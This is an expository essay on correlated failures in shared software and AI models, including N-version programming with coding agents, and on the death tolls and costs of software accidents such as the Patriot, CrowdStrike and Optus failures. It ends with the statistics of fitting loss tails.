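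*CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) made the best-known case against a software monoculture. It argued that so many computers ran Microsoft's operating system that one flaw could disrupt critical infrastructure "in a single blow" (quoted in *The Cost of Principle*, 2003). According to EDRi, a digital rights group, it compared the danger to monoculture in farming and called for government intervention. The report was controversial. Datamation noted that many people saw its publisher, a trade association, as an adversary of Microsoft. Geer's employer fired him, saying he had not obtained its approval for the report.

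Bradner (2004) agreed about the danger but thought nobody could do much about it. If an organization used operating systems from ten vendors who shared no code, one flaw would threaten only about 10 percent of its machines, but buyers would struggle to find more than three suitable systems. Bradner added that the affected 10 percent might be important machines. The CrowdStrike outage later did enormous damage while affecting less than 1 percent of Windows computers.

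Software makers can also vary the copies of a single product. In 2006 Microsoft announced that Windows Vista would scramble its code to resist viruses and worms, so that an attack built for one copy might fail on another (CIO Insight, *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia*, 2006). *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (Birman and Schneider, 2009) defends combining a monoculture with this kind of automatic variation. Scrambling offers much less protection against accidents, because it changes how the code is arranged but not what it does; a scrambled copy of the 737 MAX's flight software, for example, would still have pushed the nose down.

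### How a better algorithm can leave everyone worse off

The argument about Windows requires a flaw that someone or something triggers. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) prove in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that a shared algorithm can do harm even when it is working normally, and even if it is more accurate than the method each user had before.

In a simplified version of their model, two firms each hire one of three applicants. One applicant is outstanding and the other two are equally ordinary. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked applicant on its list still available. A firm can use its own recruiter, who ranks the outstanding applicant first 60 percent of the time, second 20 percent and third 20 percent. Or it can buy a ranking from a vendor whose algorithm ranks that applicant first 70 percent of the time, second 15 percent and third 15 percent.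 The recruiters make mistakes independently, but if both firms buy from the vendor, they get the same list.

The table gives a firm's chance of hiring the outstanding applicant.

| | Other firm uses its recruiter | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its recruiter | 44% | 40.5% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 50.5% | 42.5% |

Each firm has a better chance of hiring the outstanding applicant if it buys the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. Both therefore buy it, and each firm's chance falls to 42.5 percent, from 44 percent when both used recruiters. The chance that neither firm hires the outstanding applicant rises from 12 percent to 15 percent.

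The recruiters do better as a pair because the second one judges the applicants separately. If the first firm passes over the outstanding applicant, the second firm still picks that person 70 percent of the time with its own recruiter, but only half the time with the shared list. In this example, sharing the algorithm does no harm if it ranks the outstanding applicant first at least 76 percent of the time.

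Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that such a trap exists for any level of recruiter accuracy if, roughly, a second independent ranking is worth having and a firm does better when its competitor ranks less accurately. The losses they calculate are small. The quality of the people hired falls by about 4 percent in one case with three applicants and by about 0.2 percent in a case with three firms. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) finds no grave risk to overall welfare in the hiring market it models.

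The theorem concerns the average quality of many decisions, so it is not evidence about the size of the worst accident. But it shows that competition may not prevent a monoculture, because each firm can have a good reason to join even if the monoculture makes them all worse off. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) reply in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that firms also profit from information their competitors lack, which limits how bad the result can get.

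### The same people failed everywhere

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, looked at whether the errors of different systems fall on the same people. They measured this with a ratio:

$$\text{Homogenization} = \frac{\text{share of people whom every system fails}}{\text{share that independent systems would all fail}}$$

Suppose three lenders' systems each wrongly reject 10 percent of applicants. If their errors were independent, all three would wrongly reject the same applicant in 0.1 percent of cases. If the actual rate is 2 percent, the ratio of the actual rate to the expected rate is 20.

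Bommasani and colleagues tested the effect of sharing training data by training sets of models on German credit records and US census data. In some sets, every model learned from the same records, and in others, each model had its own sample from the same source. Models trained on the same records generally failed the same people more often. Error rates were almost identical in the two kinds of sets, so testing only each model's accuracy would not have revealed the difference.

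Bommasani and colleagues got mixed results when models shared a foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to particular tasks. In tests on photographs of celebrities, models trained from scratch on that one collection were more likely to fail on the same people than models adapted from a shared foundation model. They suspect that the foundation model's much larger training set kept the adapted models from learning the quirks of the photographs. Sharing a broadly trained model may therefore be safer than building separate models from the same narrow data.

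Hedden and Raghavan object that a monoculture doesn't leave more people unemployed. If two firms each hire one of three applicants, one applicant goes without a job whether or not the firms share a ranking. With random rankings, each applicant has a one in three chance of being left out either way. This is a good argument about jobs, but it doesn't carry over to accidents, because the number of accidents isn't fixed. If two hospitals' systems both miss the same rare disease, no other patient gains a diagnosis as a result.

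### What AI users can share

Two companies can use different AI products and still share a fault, because the products can have layers of technology in common. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) lists several causes of error that AI systems can share, including training data, a common ancestor model, a vendor's training methods and the surrounding tools. The table covers five layers where a fault could reach many users.

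| Shared layer | Failure it allows | Does a second provider help? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (the learned numbers that determine a model's behavior) | Every product built on the model mishandles the same input | Yes, if its model has a separate origin |
| Provider | An outage, bad update or wrong setting affects all its customers at once | Yes |
| Training data | Competing models repeat the same false belief or bad habit | Often not |
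| Safety filter (a program that screens requests and answers) | It blocks legitimate work, or misses the same harmful request, for every model behind it | Only if it uses a different filter |
| Cloud (rented computers and networks) | Models from several providers stop together | Only if it uses a different cloud |

A hospital that buys from three AI providers so that it has two backups could still lose all three in one cloud failure if they rent computers from the same company. Even if the providers use separate clouds, their models may have learned from the same websites. Ghanem cites a study of about 331,000 programs written by nine AI models. At least 62 percent of the programs had security weaknesses, and the models made broadly the same coding errors.

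Failures at the provider and cloud layers usually stop a service, so people notice them within minutes. A fault in the weights or the training data produces wrong answers while everything appears to work, and it can go unnoticed for months. Such a fault normally does harm one case at a time, when a user happens to ask a question that triggers it, but a news event could prompt millions of people to ask that question on the same day. A provider can replace a faulty model on its own servers, but it can't recall copies that other companies have downloaded and adapted.

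Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, distinguish the failure of one widely adopted model from several models failing together. They criticize the European Union's AI Act for tying systemic risk to the most advanced models, which the Act identifies mainly by the computing power used to train them. A smaller model built into critical infrastructure could fall outside the rules. The number and importance of a model's users probably matter at least as much as its abilities for estimating the worst accident it could cause.

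### How often different models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two language models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. Across 71 models and 14,042 questions, the average pair agreed 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. In a second set of 349 models and 12,032 questions, many with ten possible answers, the figures were 42 percent and 13 percent. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer more than 99 percent of the time when both were wrong.

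More accurate models agreed more in their errors. In the set of 71, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 percentage points more often than two average models. Having the same developer added only about 2 points.

These figures probably overstate how alike the models are. Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, so even unrelated models would agree more often than if they chose wrong answers at random. The link between accuracy and shared errors may be partly due to mistakes in the answer keys. If the key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer are counted as making the same error, and such questions make up a growing share of recorded errors as models improve. The newest models in the study date from late 2024.

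Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring. In one simulation, 20 firms ranked applicants for the same job, and each firm interviewed its top quarter. If the rankings were random, only 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interview. If all the firms used one model, 75 percent would get none. When each firm used a different language model, about 20 percent got none, which is much closer to the result for random rankings than to the result for a single shared model. Some of these applicants were presumably unsuitable, and independent judges would have rejected them too.

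Ross and colleagues tested newer models in the study of AI traders that supplied the previous section's variance figures. Those figures imply an average correlation of about 0.48 between the models, excluding their sensible responses to mispriced shares. Across the 21 pairs of the seven models, a pair's average general ability explained roughly half of the differences in correlation.

Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. Ross and colleagues conclude that two capable models from different companies are more correlated than two weak models from one company. If that is true in general, buying from several leading companies gives less protection than it seems to. But only three of the 21 pairs came from a single company, which is too few to show that the company doesn't matter. Also, because each model appears in six pairs, one unusual model could produce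 much of the trend, and standard significance tests overstate the strength of the evidence.

### Independently written programs

In N-version programming, a method engineers developed decades ago, several teams of human programmers write the same program separately. A computer then runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. The method assumes that the versions rarely fail on the same input.

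In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities, working without contact, each wrote a program that decided from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Every program had to pass 200 tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on one million random inputs and found that programs failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) describes the experiment and repeats it with AI.

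Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had already explained how this could happen without any contact between programmers. Some inputs are hard for everyone. Let θ(x) be the chance that a newly written version fails on input x. The chance that two versions both fail on a random input is then

$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta^2] = E[\theta]^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

If the versions failed independently, only the first term would remain. The second term is positive whenever some inputs are harder than others. Suppose that 99 percent of inputs never cause a failure, and that each version has a 10 percent chance of failing on any of the rest. A single version then fails on one in 1,000 inputs. Two versions both fail on one in 10,000, whereas with independent failures they would both fail on one in a million. The beta-factor model with a β of 0.1 also gives about one in 10,000.

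Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller replied that teams using different methods may find different inputs hard. If the two methods have difficulty functions θ₁ and θ₂, then

$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta_1]\,E[\theta_2] + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_1, \theta_2)$$

The covariance is negative if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, and the pair is then safer than one whose versions fail independently. In the example above, the two versions would never fail together if the methods had trouble with completely different inputs. Diversity therefore helps most when it changes which inputs are hard, and hiring a second team with the same training may not do that.

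### What happened when AI wrote the versions

Ron and colleagues gave the 1986 specification to AI coding agents, using 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the same 200 tests. On a million random inputs, two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Most of the faulty programs made the same geometrical mistake. They had to find the smallest circle containing three points, but they calculated the circle passing through all three, which can be larger. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs written by agents from several companies.

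Taking a majority vote among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Ron and colleagues treat this as strong evidence for N-version programming, but most of the gain came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times. Discarding that program would have lowered the average to about 173 without any voting. Voting did little against the shared mistake. About 68 percent of the possible trios never failed, and the rest failed about 416 times on average, presumably because most included at least two programs with the same mistake.

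Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, ran a broader test with twelve models, 224 problems and five programming languages. Voting among five programs raised the share that were fully correct from 88 to 91 percent. That was 44 percent of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently, and the figure fell to 24 percent when all five came from one model. Changing the programming language helped a little, and changing the instructions hardly helped at all.

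In this study, stronger models had more distinctive failures, the opposite of what Kim and colleagues and Ross and colleagues found. The way Nogueira and colleagues scored similarity may explain part of the disagreement. For each problem, they compared which of ten ordinary tests two programs failed. If both programs fail the same single test, the score is 3, the maximum. If one of them also fails four other tests, the score is only 1, even though the better program fails no test that the other passes. This will often happen when a strong model is compared with weaker ones, so the strong model can look more independent than it is.

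The studies also measured different things. Two models can fail on mostly different questions and still choose the same wrong answer whenever they both miss one. It isn't yet clear whether better models are becoming more alike in their failures, but both programming studies found that failures are far from independent.

### The case for monoculture

Bruce Schneier, who helped write the 2003 report, later listed flaws in the case for diversity. *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010) argues that one operating system secured by experts is much safer than two run by people who know each of them less well. It also argues that two systems provide little diversity compared with the hundreds of varieties of potato grown in South America. Diversity may even make a network less secure, it adds, because an attacker can choose the weakest system.

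A single product can also learn faster from its accidents. Suppose that a million machines run one product with a hidden fault, that each machine fails once in 10,000 years on average, and that the maker needs a tenth of a year after the first failure to repair them all. By the formula used earlier for faults that strike one machine at a time, the expected number of accidents is

$$1 + \frac{1{,}000{,}000}{10{,}000} \times 0.1 = 11$$

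If the machines were instead divided equally among ten products, each with a different fault of the same kind, each product could expect two accidents, for a total of 20. The total is higher because every maker has to wait for its own first accident to learn of its fault. This assumes that makers learn nothing from one another, which is too pessimistic, although CrowdStrike did repeat Symantec's mistake 17 years later. It also assumes that each of the ten products has only as many faults as the single product would. If the ten makers had to share one testing budget, each product would probably have more.

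A monoculture's advantage of fast learning disappears when a fault strikes every copy at once, because all the machines fail before anyone can learn from the first failure. With ten products instead of one, failures would be more frequent but smaller, and customers of a failed product could switch to one of the other nine. A monoculture therefore suits software whose faults have rare, local triggers better than software that receives instant worldwide updates. Many AI services are exposed to both kinds of fault.

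Organizations can also share one system that combines several models. Hedden and Raghavan simulated firms hiring from a pool of 1,000 applicants under three arrangements. The firms hired the best people when they all used the average of many independent estimates. They did slightly worse when each firm used its own estimate, and worse still when they all used the same single estimate. Averaging helps because independent errors partly cancel, so it would help less with language models whose errors are correlated. The program that combined the models' answers would also be a new shared component that could fail for every user at once.

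Accuracy can matter more than diversity. In hiring simulations by Kim and colleagues, firms hired the best people when each used one of the latest models, even though those models were more correlated with each other than a random selection of models. A firm that chose a worse model for the sake of diversity would probably have hired worse people.

Correlated errors weaken the case for spreading users across several AI models. If models from ten companies have half their faults in common, dividing users among them gives up some of the benefits of a single well-tested product and still leaves everyone exposed to the shared faults. But a second provider with its own cloud remains a good defense against an outage or a bad update at the first, because those failures don't depend on what the models learned in training.

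## Why software failures kill few people and cost so much

CrowdStrike's update crashed about 8.5 million computers, and nobody has recorded a death from it. The flight software on the Boeing 737 MAX failed on two aircraft, and 346 people died. The number of deaths therefore depends much less on how many machines fail than on what they control and whether anyone can take over from them in time.

### What software needs in order to kill

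A program has no store of energy or poison of its own, unlike a tank of chlorine or a reactor core, which stays hot after shutdown. It can kill only by misdirecting something dangerous or failing to provide protection that people rely on. The Therac-25 could kill because its computer controlled a beam that was dangerous to living tissue, as Leveson explains in *Safeware*. A similar coding error in the clinic's billing program would have produced a wrong invoice.

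Most programs are more like the billing program. According to the ILO Encyclopaedia (2011), a reference work on workplace safety, most computer failures injure nobody.

Many machines are also safe when they stop. An airliner that cannot take off stays at the gate, where its passengers are safer than in the air. The CrowdStrike outage mostly stopped machines, so it led to cancelled flights rather than crashes. Stopping is dangerous only when a system has to keep working, as a ventilator or the guidance units on Ariane 5 do.

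When computers stop, people can often do the work by hand. Healthcare Brew reports that the hospital group Mass General Brigham switched to paper records during the CrowdStrike outage. Paper is slow, and the delay costs money, but a nurse can still read a paper chart and give the right drug.

The number of people within reach of each machine also limits deaths. An infusion pump can kill the patient connected to it, and an airliner can kill the people aboard and some on the ground. Financial losses have no such limit, because people and businesses far from the machine can depend on it. If an airline's crew-scheduling computer fails, the airline loses money, and so do its passengers, the hotels expecting them and the companies whose meetings they miss.

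Six accidents from 1995 to 2003 illustrate how much the death toll depends on the number of people per machine. The accidents, taken from a list of software-related deaths by the technology magazine eWeek, killed 397 people, 384 of them in two airliner crashes. The other four involved radiation treatment, an infusion pump, a military aircraft and a power cut across the northeastern United States and Canada, and none killed more than five people. Software was only part of the cause of the airliner crashes. A jury held the maker of the flight-management system 17 percent responsible for one of them, near Cali in Colombia.

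Software could still kill a great many people if it controlled or advised on something dangerous enough. In 1979, US missile-warning computers reported a major Soviet nuclear attack after someone loaded training data just as a circuit in a ground station briefly failed. According to *Machine Failing*, a study of software's role in military accidents, the United States began retaliation measures because of the false report. No missiles were launched and nobody died, so a record of deaths leaves out what may have been one of the most dangerous software failures of the century.

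### MacKenzie's count

In the 1994 paper *Computer-related accidental death*, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie tried to count the accidental deaths up to 1992 in which computers had played a part. He arrived at roughly 1,100, and attributed few of them to software error and most to the way people and computers interacted.

According to yabrielus' *MacKenzie (1994), “Computer-related accidental death”* (2018), a Korean outline of the paper, MacKenzie first decided what counted as a death, an accident and a computer, and what made a death "related" to a computer. He then divided the causes into physical faults, software errors and problems of human-computer interaction. The last group covered medical, military, aviation and robot accidents, and accidents in other automated plants.

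The small share for software error depends partly on that division. Someone using MacKenzie's categories could reasonably file both 737 MAX crashes under human-computer interaction, because Boeing was relying on the pilots to step in, even though better software would have prevented the crashes. *Machine Failing* describes a similar dispute over the USS John McCain, a destroyer that hit an oil tanker in 2017, killing ten sailors. The Navy initially blamed the crew, but later investigations found problems with the ship's navigation software.

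Better software would probably have prevented some of MacKenzie's interaction accidents too, so his figure for software error probably understates how many deaths software caused. He thought design flaws alone rarely caused computer-related deaths, because several things usually had to go wrong together.

The total of 1,100 deaths depends less on how one classifies the causes. It is small for all the years up to 1992, and the two MAX crashes later killed almost a third as many people in less than five months. But MacKenzie considered his own data inadequate, and computers controlled far fewer dangerous things in 1992 than they do now.

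He also suggested that a low death count isn't a fixed property of computers, because people who believe computers are dangerous take precautions that make them safer. People who trust computers may skip those precautions and so make them dangerous. The Therac-25 fits this pattern, since its maker trusted the software enough to leave out hardware safeguards. A count of deaths also leaves out the lives that computers save, for example when automation keeps workers away from dangerous machinery.

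### The Patriot failure at Dhahran

On February 25, 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. A Patriot air-defense battery was on duty nearby but never fired at the missile. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a General Accounting Office investigation for Congress, traced the failure to the way the battery's computer kept time.

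Once the radar had detected a missile, the computer used the time to predict where the missile would be next and searched only that area. The system's clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers, and the computer converted the count to seconds with 24 bits of precision, which can't represent a tenth exactly. The resulting error was tiny at first, but it grew the longer the computer ran without a restart.

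| Hours since restart | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the search area (meters) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours of running, the search area had moved so far that a Scud would be outside it. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours. The Army had designed the Patriot to move around Europe and run for only a few hours in each place, and had never before used it against Scuds.

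The Army learned of the problem two weeks before the attack, when Israeli data showed the search area shifting by 20 percent after eight hours. Officials assumed other users did not run their batteries for so long. They released corrected software on February 16, and on February 21 they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. Restarting the computer took 60 to 90 seconds, and doing so every few hours would have prevented the failure. The corrected software reached Dhahran on February 26, the day after the attack.

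The Scud's explosive killed the soldiers. The Patriot's software did harm by failing to act, so in this case doing nothing was not safe. A battery with a correct clock might still have missed, and GAO established only that this one had no chance of intercepting the missile. The death toll depended on how many people were in the building the missile happened to hit. Other Patriots with the same software had the same growing error, but it could lead to deaths only if a Scud arrived after a battery had been running for too long.

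### What the CrowdStrike outage cost

The most widely used estimate of the outage's cost comes from the insurer Parametrix, whose *CrowdStrike's Impact on the Fortune 500* puts the direct losses of the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion. *CrowdStrike Disruption* (Cappelletti, 2024), an article for the Society of Actuaries, gives the figures for the three sectors below.

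| Sector | Direct loss | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Health care | $1.94 billion | 36% |
| Finance | $1.15 billion | 21% |
| Air travel | $0.86 billion | 16% |
| All others | About $1.45 billion | 27% |

These losses consist of lost revenue and extra expenses. CrowdStrike had 298 customers among the 500 companies, so the average loss was about $18 million per customer. The losses were very uneven. Delta Air Lines was still cancelling flights five days later and claimed $500 million, while CrowdStrike argued that its contract limited its liability to Delta to less than $10 million.

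The $5.4 billion excludes losses at smaller American companies, at companies based elsewhere, and at businesses whose own computers worked but whose suppliers' computers did not. Parametrix modeled the figure from its monitoring of technology services and its experience with earlier failures, rather than adding up audited losses. The worldwide cost was presumably higher, but nobody has measured it.

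Insurance covered only a small part of the losses. Parametrix expected insurers to pay 10 to 20 percent of the losses it had estimated, or $540 million to $1.08 billion. CyberCube, a company that analyzes cyber risk, put insured losses worldwide at $400 million to $1.5 billion. A preliminary estimate from the rating agency Fitch was much higher, at roughly $5 billion to $9 billion as Cappelletti reads it. Fitch and Parametrix measured different groups of companies, but that can hardly explain the whole difference unless companies outside the Fortune 500 were much better insured.

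Cappelletti's account of the policies makes the lower figures easier to believe. Ordinary business-interruption insurance usually pays only if something has physically damaged the customer's property, which a computer crash does not do. Some cyber policies cover only malicious acts. Many policies also exclude the first four to 12 hours of an interruption, and CrowdStrike published a fix within 12 hours.

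CyberCube thought the CrowdStrike outage might be the largest single loss in the history of cyber insurance. But it also said, in Insurance Journal's *Insured Losses From CrowdStrike Outage Could Reach $1.5B, CyberCube Says*, that the event "does not come close to the destructive potential" for which leading insurers hold capital. So the worst cyber loss on record may be far smaller than the losses insurers prepare for. Their scenarios could be too pessimistic, or the record could be too short to include a really bad year. We can't tell which from this comment alone, but it is a good reason not to treat the CrowdStrike loss as an upper limit.

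Cappelletti also considers the outage far from the worst case, because a fix came quickly and the computers were recoverable. A worse failure might permanently damage computers, black out a region or disable industrial cooling systems. Loss of cooling could cause fires and explosions, which might kill many people.

### Deaths that would be hard to notice

Nobody has recorded a death from the CrowdStrike outage, but it may have caused some. If a scan comes five hours late, the patient may die weeks afterwards, and the doctor will record the disease as the cause of death.

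In a 2025 study in *JAMA Network Open*, researchers at the University of California San Diego monitored hospitals' internet-connected systems before, during and after the CrowdStrike outage and noted which ones stopped responding. Becker's Hospital Review's *CrowdStrike crash disrupted digital services at 750+ US hospitals* reports that 759 of 2,232 hospitals, or 34 percent, lost at least one service. The researchers found 1,098 disrupted services, 239 of them for patient care, including fetal monitoring and viewing X-rays. The median hospital's disruption lasted about five hours.

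CrowdStrike called the study "junk science". It said the researchers had not checked whether the systems ran Windows or CrowdStrike's software. It also said they had ignored an unrelated outage of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, at around the same time, and had not confirmed the findings with any of the hospitals.

These are reasonable objections to the number 759. Watching the same systems before and after the outage helps rule out services that are often down, but it cannot separate two overlapping outages. Fierce Healthcare's *CrowdStrike IT outage disrupted digital services at hundreds of hospitals, study estimates* (2025) reports that the researchers acknowledged a system may stop responding for other reasons. Their method also had more trouble detecting services in the cloud or behind firewalls, so it may have missed some disruption.

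There is much less doubt that the outage disrupted some hospitals. Some members of the American Hospital Association reported little or no trouble that day, while others reported disruptions to medical technology and communications (AHA, 2024).

The study did not examine whether any patients were harmed. If the disruption caused one extra death for every 50 of the 759 hospitals, about 15 people would have died, and no hospital could have distinguished its one extra death from those in an ordinary week. Hidden deaths on that scale would matter a great deal, but the harm would still be mostly financial. Even one death at each of the 759 hospitals, valued at the $6 million per life that Wheatley and colleagues use for nuclear accidents, would come to $4.6 billion, which is less than Parametrix's estimate of the financial loss.

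Investigators can connect deaths to an outage more easily when it blocks emergency calls, because there is a record of who tried to call. On September 18, 2025, engineers were upgrading 18 firewalls for Optus, an Australian phone company. After 15 successful upgrades, an engineer who doubted the procedure took the 16th firewall out of service as a precaution before upgrading it, but nobody had redirected its traffic. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025) explains that the network automatically rerouted ordinary calls but not emergency calls.

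The Optus outage lasted almost 14 hours. In that time 605 people called the emergency number, and about 75 percent of the calls did not connect (Manekar and Lahiri, 2025, *Inquiry into deadly Optus emergency call outage found failures in firewall upgrade*). Optus initially linked four deaths to the outage (Information Age). Chisholm's *Senate Estimates Opening Statement* gave the Australian government's figure as three, and in December Manekar and Lahiri reported two.

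The Optus failure is a borderline case of a software-caused accident. The procedure for installing the new firewall software was at fault, not the software itself, and a timer setting may also have been at fault. Optus had cut the timer for emergency calls from 600 seconds to 10 to help certain Google phones that had trouble reconnecting after a failed call. An independent review found that this was the only significant difference between how Optus and other networks handled emergency calls, and Optus has since changed it back. Phones should also have been able to switch to another company's network, and the review called their failure to do so "most troubling", according to TelSoc's *News and Events*.

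The usual protections were weak here. People turn to an emergency line when something else has already gone wrong, so there was little backup when the line itself failed. The failure was also hard to detect, because ordinary calls still worked and Optus monitored emergency calls only as a national total, which hid a problem in a few regions. Optus did not notify the government until 2:45 that afternoon, and seven minutes later it reported that the problem was over.

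At a rate of two deaths per roughly 450 failed calls, an outage that blocked 100,000 emergency calls would lead to about 440 deaths. This estimate is very rough, because it is based on only two deaths, and either person might have died even if an ambulance had come. But it suggests that software that controls nothing dangerous could kill hundreds of people if its failure cut off help for long enough over a large enough area.

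Financial losses from this kind of outage still spread much further than deaths. When the network of Telstra, another Australian phone company, failed in July 2026, 604 emergency calls ran into errors. The outage also disrupted payment terminals at as many as 80,000 businesses and stopped some regional trains, according to a summary of Australian Senate evidence by The Nationals, a political party. Regulators can add to the cost. ACMA (2026), the Australian communications regulator, has taken Optus to court over 1,005 alleged breaches, each with a maximum penalty of 250,000 Australian dollars, or about 251 million in total.

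### Thought experiment: 100,000 driverless cars

A fleet of driverless cars combines a fault that can strike everywhere at once with machines that can kill. Suppose that a bad update makes 100,000 cars fail at the same moment, that 40 percent of them are moving, and that 1 percent of the moving cars have a crash that kills one person. The number of deaths is

$$100{,}000 \times 0.40 \times 0.01 = 400$$

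Those 400 deaths would be slightly more than the two MAX crashes caused, and they would happen within seconds. The loss of life would also outweigh the financial loss, which is the reverse of the usual pattern. At $6 million per life, the deaths would count as $2.4 billion, while keeping all 100,000 cars off the road for a month would cost $600 million if each car earned $200 a day.

All three numbers are invented, and doubling any of them doubles the deaths, but some are more uncertain than others. An operator knows how many cars it has. The share of cars that are moving might be 10 percent before dawn, which would mean 100 deaths, and it can never exceed 100 percent, which would mean 1,000. The assumed chance of a fatal crash could be wrong by a factor of 100 or more.

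| Chance that a moving car has a fatal crash | Deaths |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 4 |
| 0.1% | 40 |
| 1% | 400 |
| 10% | 4,000 |

That chance depends on what the cars do when they fail. If they brake gently and turn on their hazard lights, 0.01 percent may be closer, though some people could still die later because stopped cars were blocking ambulances. Robotaxis in Wuhan have already stopped as a fleet. If the cars lose their steering at highway speed, or keep driving on false data about the road, 1 percent could be too low. A separate braking system that did not use the faulty software could prevent more deaths than halving the fleet, much as independent circuits kept the Therac-20 from injuring anyone.

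The result also assumes one death per crash. If the same update went to 1,000 airliners in flight with 150 people on each, and 1 percent of them crashed, 1,500 people would die. That is almost four times as many deaths as in the car example, with a fortieth as many machines in motion.

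## What the records of software accidents can show

The driverless-car example used invented numbers. Forecasters would rather estimate the severity tail from past accidents. The statistics are simple, but they require a list of accidents with a measured loss for each, and most existing lists record something else.

### How to fit a tail

A forecaster first chooses a threshold u and keeps only the n losses above it. The tail index then depends on how far those losses lie above the threshold. The usual formula is the Hill estimator:

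$$\hat a = \frac{n}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln(x_i/u)}$$

Each x is one loss. Very large losses increase the sum and so lower the index, which means a heavier tail.

Four of the five famous cases have a known cost. The table applies the formula to them with a threshold of $300 million.

| Accident | Loss | Loss ÷ threshold | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane 5 Flight 501 | $370 million | 1.23 | 0.21 |
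| Knight Capital | $460 million | 1.53 | 0.43 |
| CrowdStrike | $5.4 billion | 18 | 2.89 |
| 737 MAX | $20 billion | 66.7 | 4.20 |

The logarithms add up to 7.73, and 4 divided by 7.73 is 0.52. That is close to the estimate of 0.55 for nuclear accidents, but the match means nothing, because people remember these four accidents partly for how expensive they were, and the threshold is arbitrary. With a threshold of $100 million, the same four accidents would give an index of 0.33.

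The standard error of the estimate is roughly

$$\text{SE} \approx \frac{\hat a}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The standard error for the four accidents is 0.26. The 95 percent range extends about two standard errors in each direction, so it runs from almost 0 to just above 1.

More accidents narrow the range for the tail exponent slowly. With 20 accidents and an estimate of 1.2, the range is about 0.7 to 1.7. At 0.7, the mean loss is infinite, and about one loss in 126 would be more than 1,000 times the threshold. At 1.7, the mean is finite, and about one loss in 126,000 would be that large. With an estimate of 1.2, a forecaster would need about 140 accidents to rule out an infinite mean.

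Twenty accidents might still be enough to compare software with nuclear power, because a range of 0.7 to 1.7 excludes 0.55, but they would not be enough if the estimate were 0.8.

A low threshold includes ordinary accidents that do not follow the power law, but a high one leaves too few accidents to fit. Analysts often try many thresholds and look for a range where the estimate stays steady. The standard error measures only chance variation, so it does not account for bias in the list of accidents.

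### What the collections leave out

*Illustrative Risks to the Public in the Use of Computer Systems* (Neumann, 2015) lists decades of computer mishaps, mostly in one line each. It marks deaths with an exclamation mark and financial losses with a dollar sign, but usually doesn't give the number of deaths or the amount lost. The entries include both fatal accidents and a car wash with badly designed controls. Neumann included mainly publicly reported cases, knew of others that had never been made public, and marked a few entries as possibly bogus. The list is useful for finding accidents, but fitting the tail of a severity distribution to it would require researching each one again.

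*Thirty Years of Software Problems in the News* (Ko, Dosono and Duriseti, 2014) draws on 386,381 English-language articles published between 1980 and 2012. The researchers searched for the word "glitch" because articles with "bug" were usually about insects or illness. They used a program to group the articles into 58,577 stories, read 6,705 of these, and found that 3,977 were about software.

Deaths were reported in 47 of those stories, 44 of which gave a number. The tolls ranged from 1 to 270, with a median of 8 and an average of about 38. Such a gap is typical of a long tail, but most of the tolls above 50 came from plane crashes, where the number of people aboard limits the toll. Financial losses varied far more, from $625 to $7 billion in a sample of 28 stories that gave an amount.

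Ko and colleagues extrapolated from their data to estimate about 15,000 deaths over the whole period, many times MacKenzie's count of about 1,100 up to 1992. Their estimate is probably too high. They read every story with six or more articles but only a sample of the rest, and applied the death rate they found to all the stories. If deadly accidents get more coverage than harmless ones, this method overcounts deaths.

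The FDA's public records of medical-device recalls usually give the reason for a recall and the number of units involved, which news stories rarely do, but they don't record any harm the fault caused. A recall of 10,000 infusion pumps may follow several deaths or none.

Cyber-loss databases include dollar amounts for some events. One of the largest, from the company Advisen, has 132,126 events from 2008 to 2020. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (Malavasi, Peters and colleagues, 2021) uses only 3,792 of them, fewer than 3 percent, because the others lacked a monetary loss or basic facts about the affected company.

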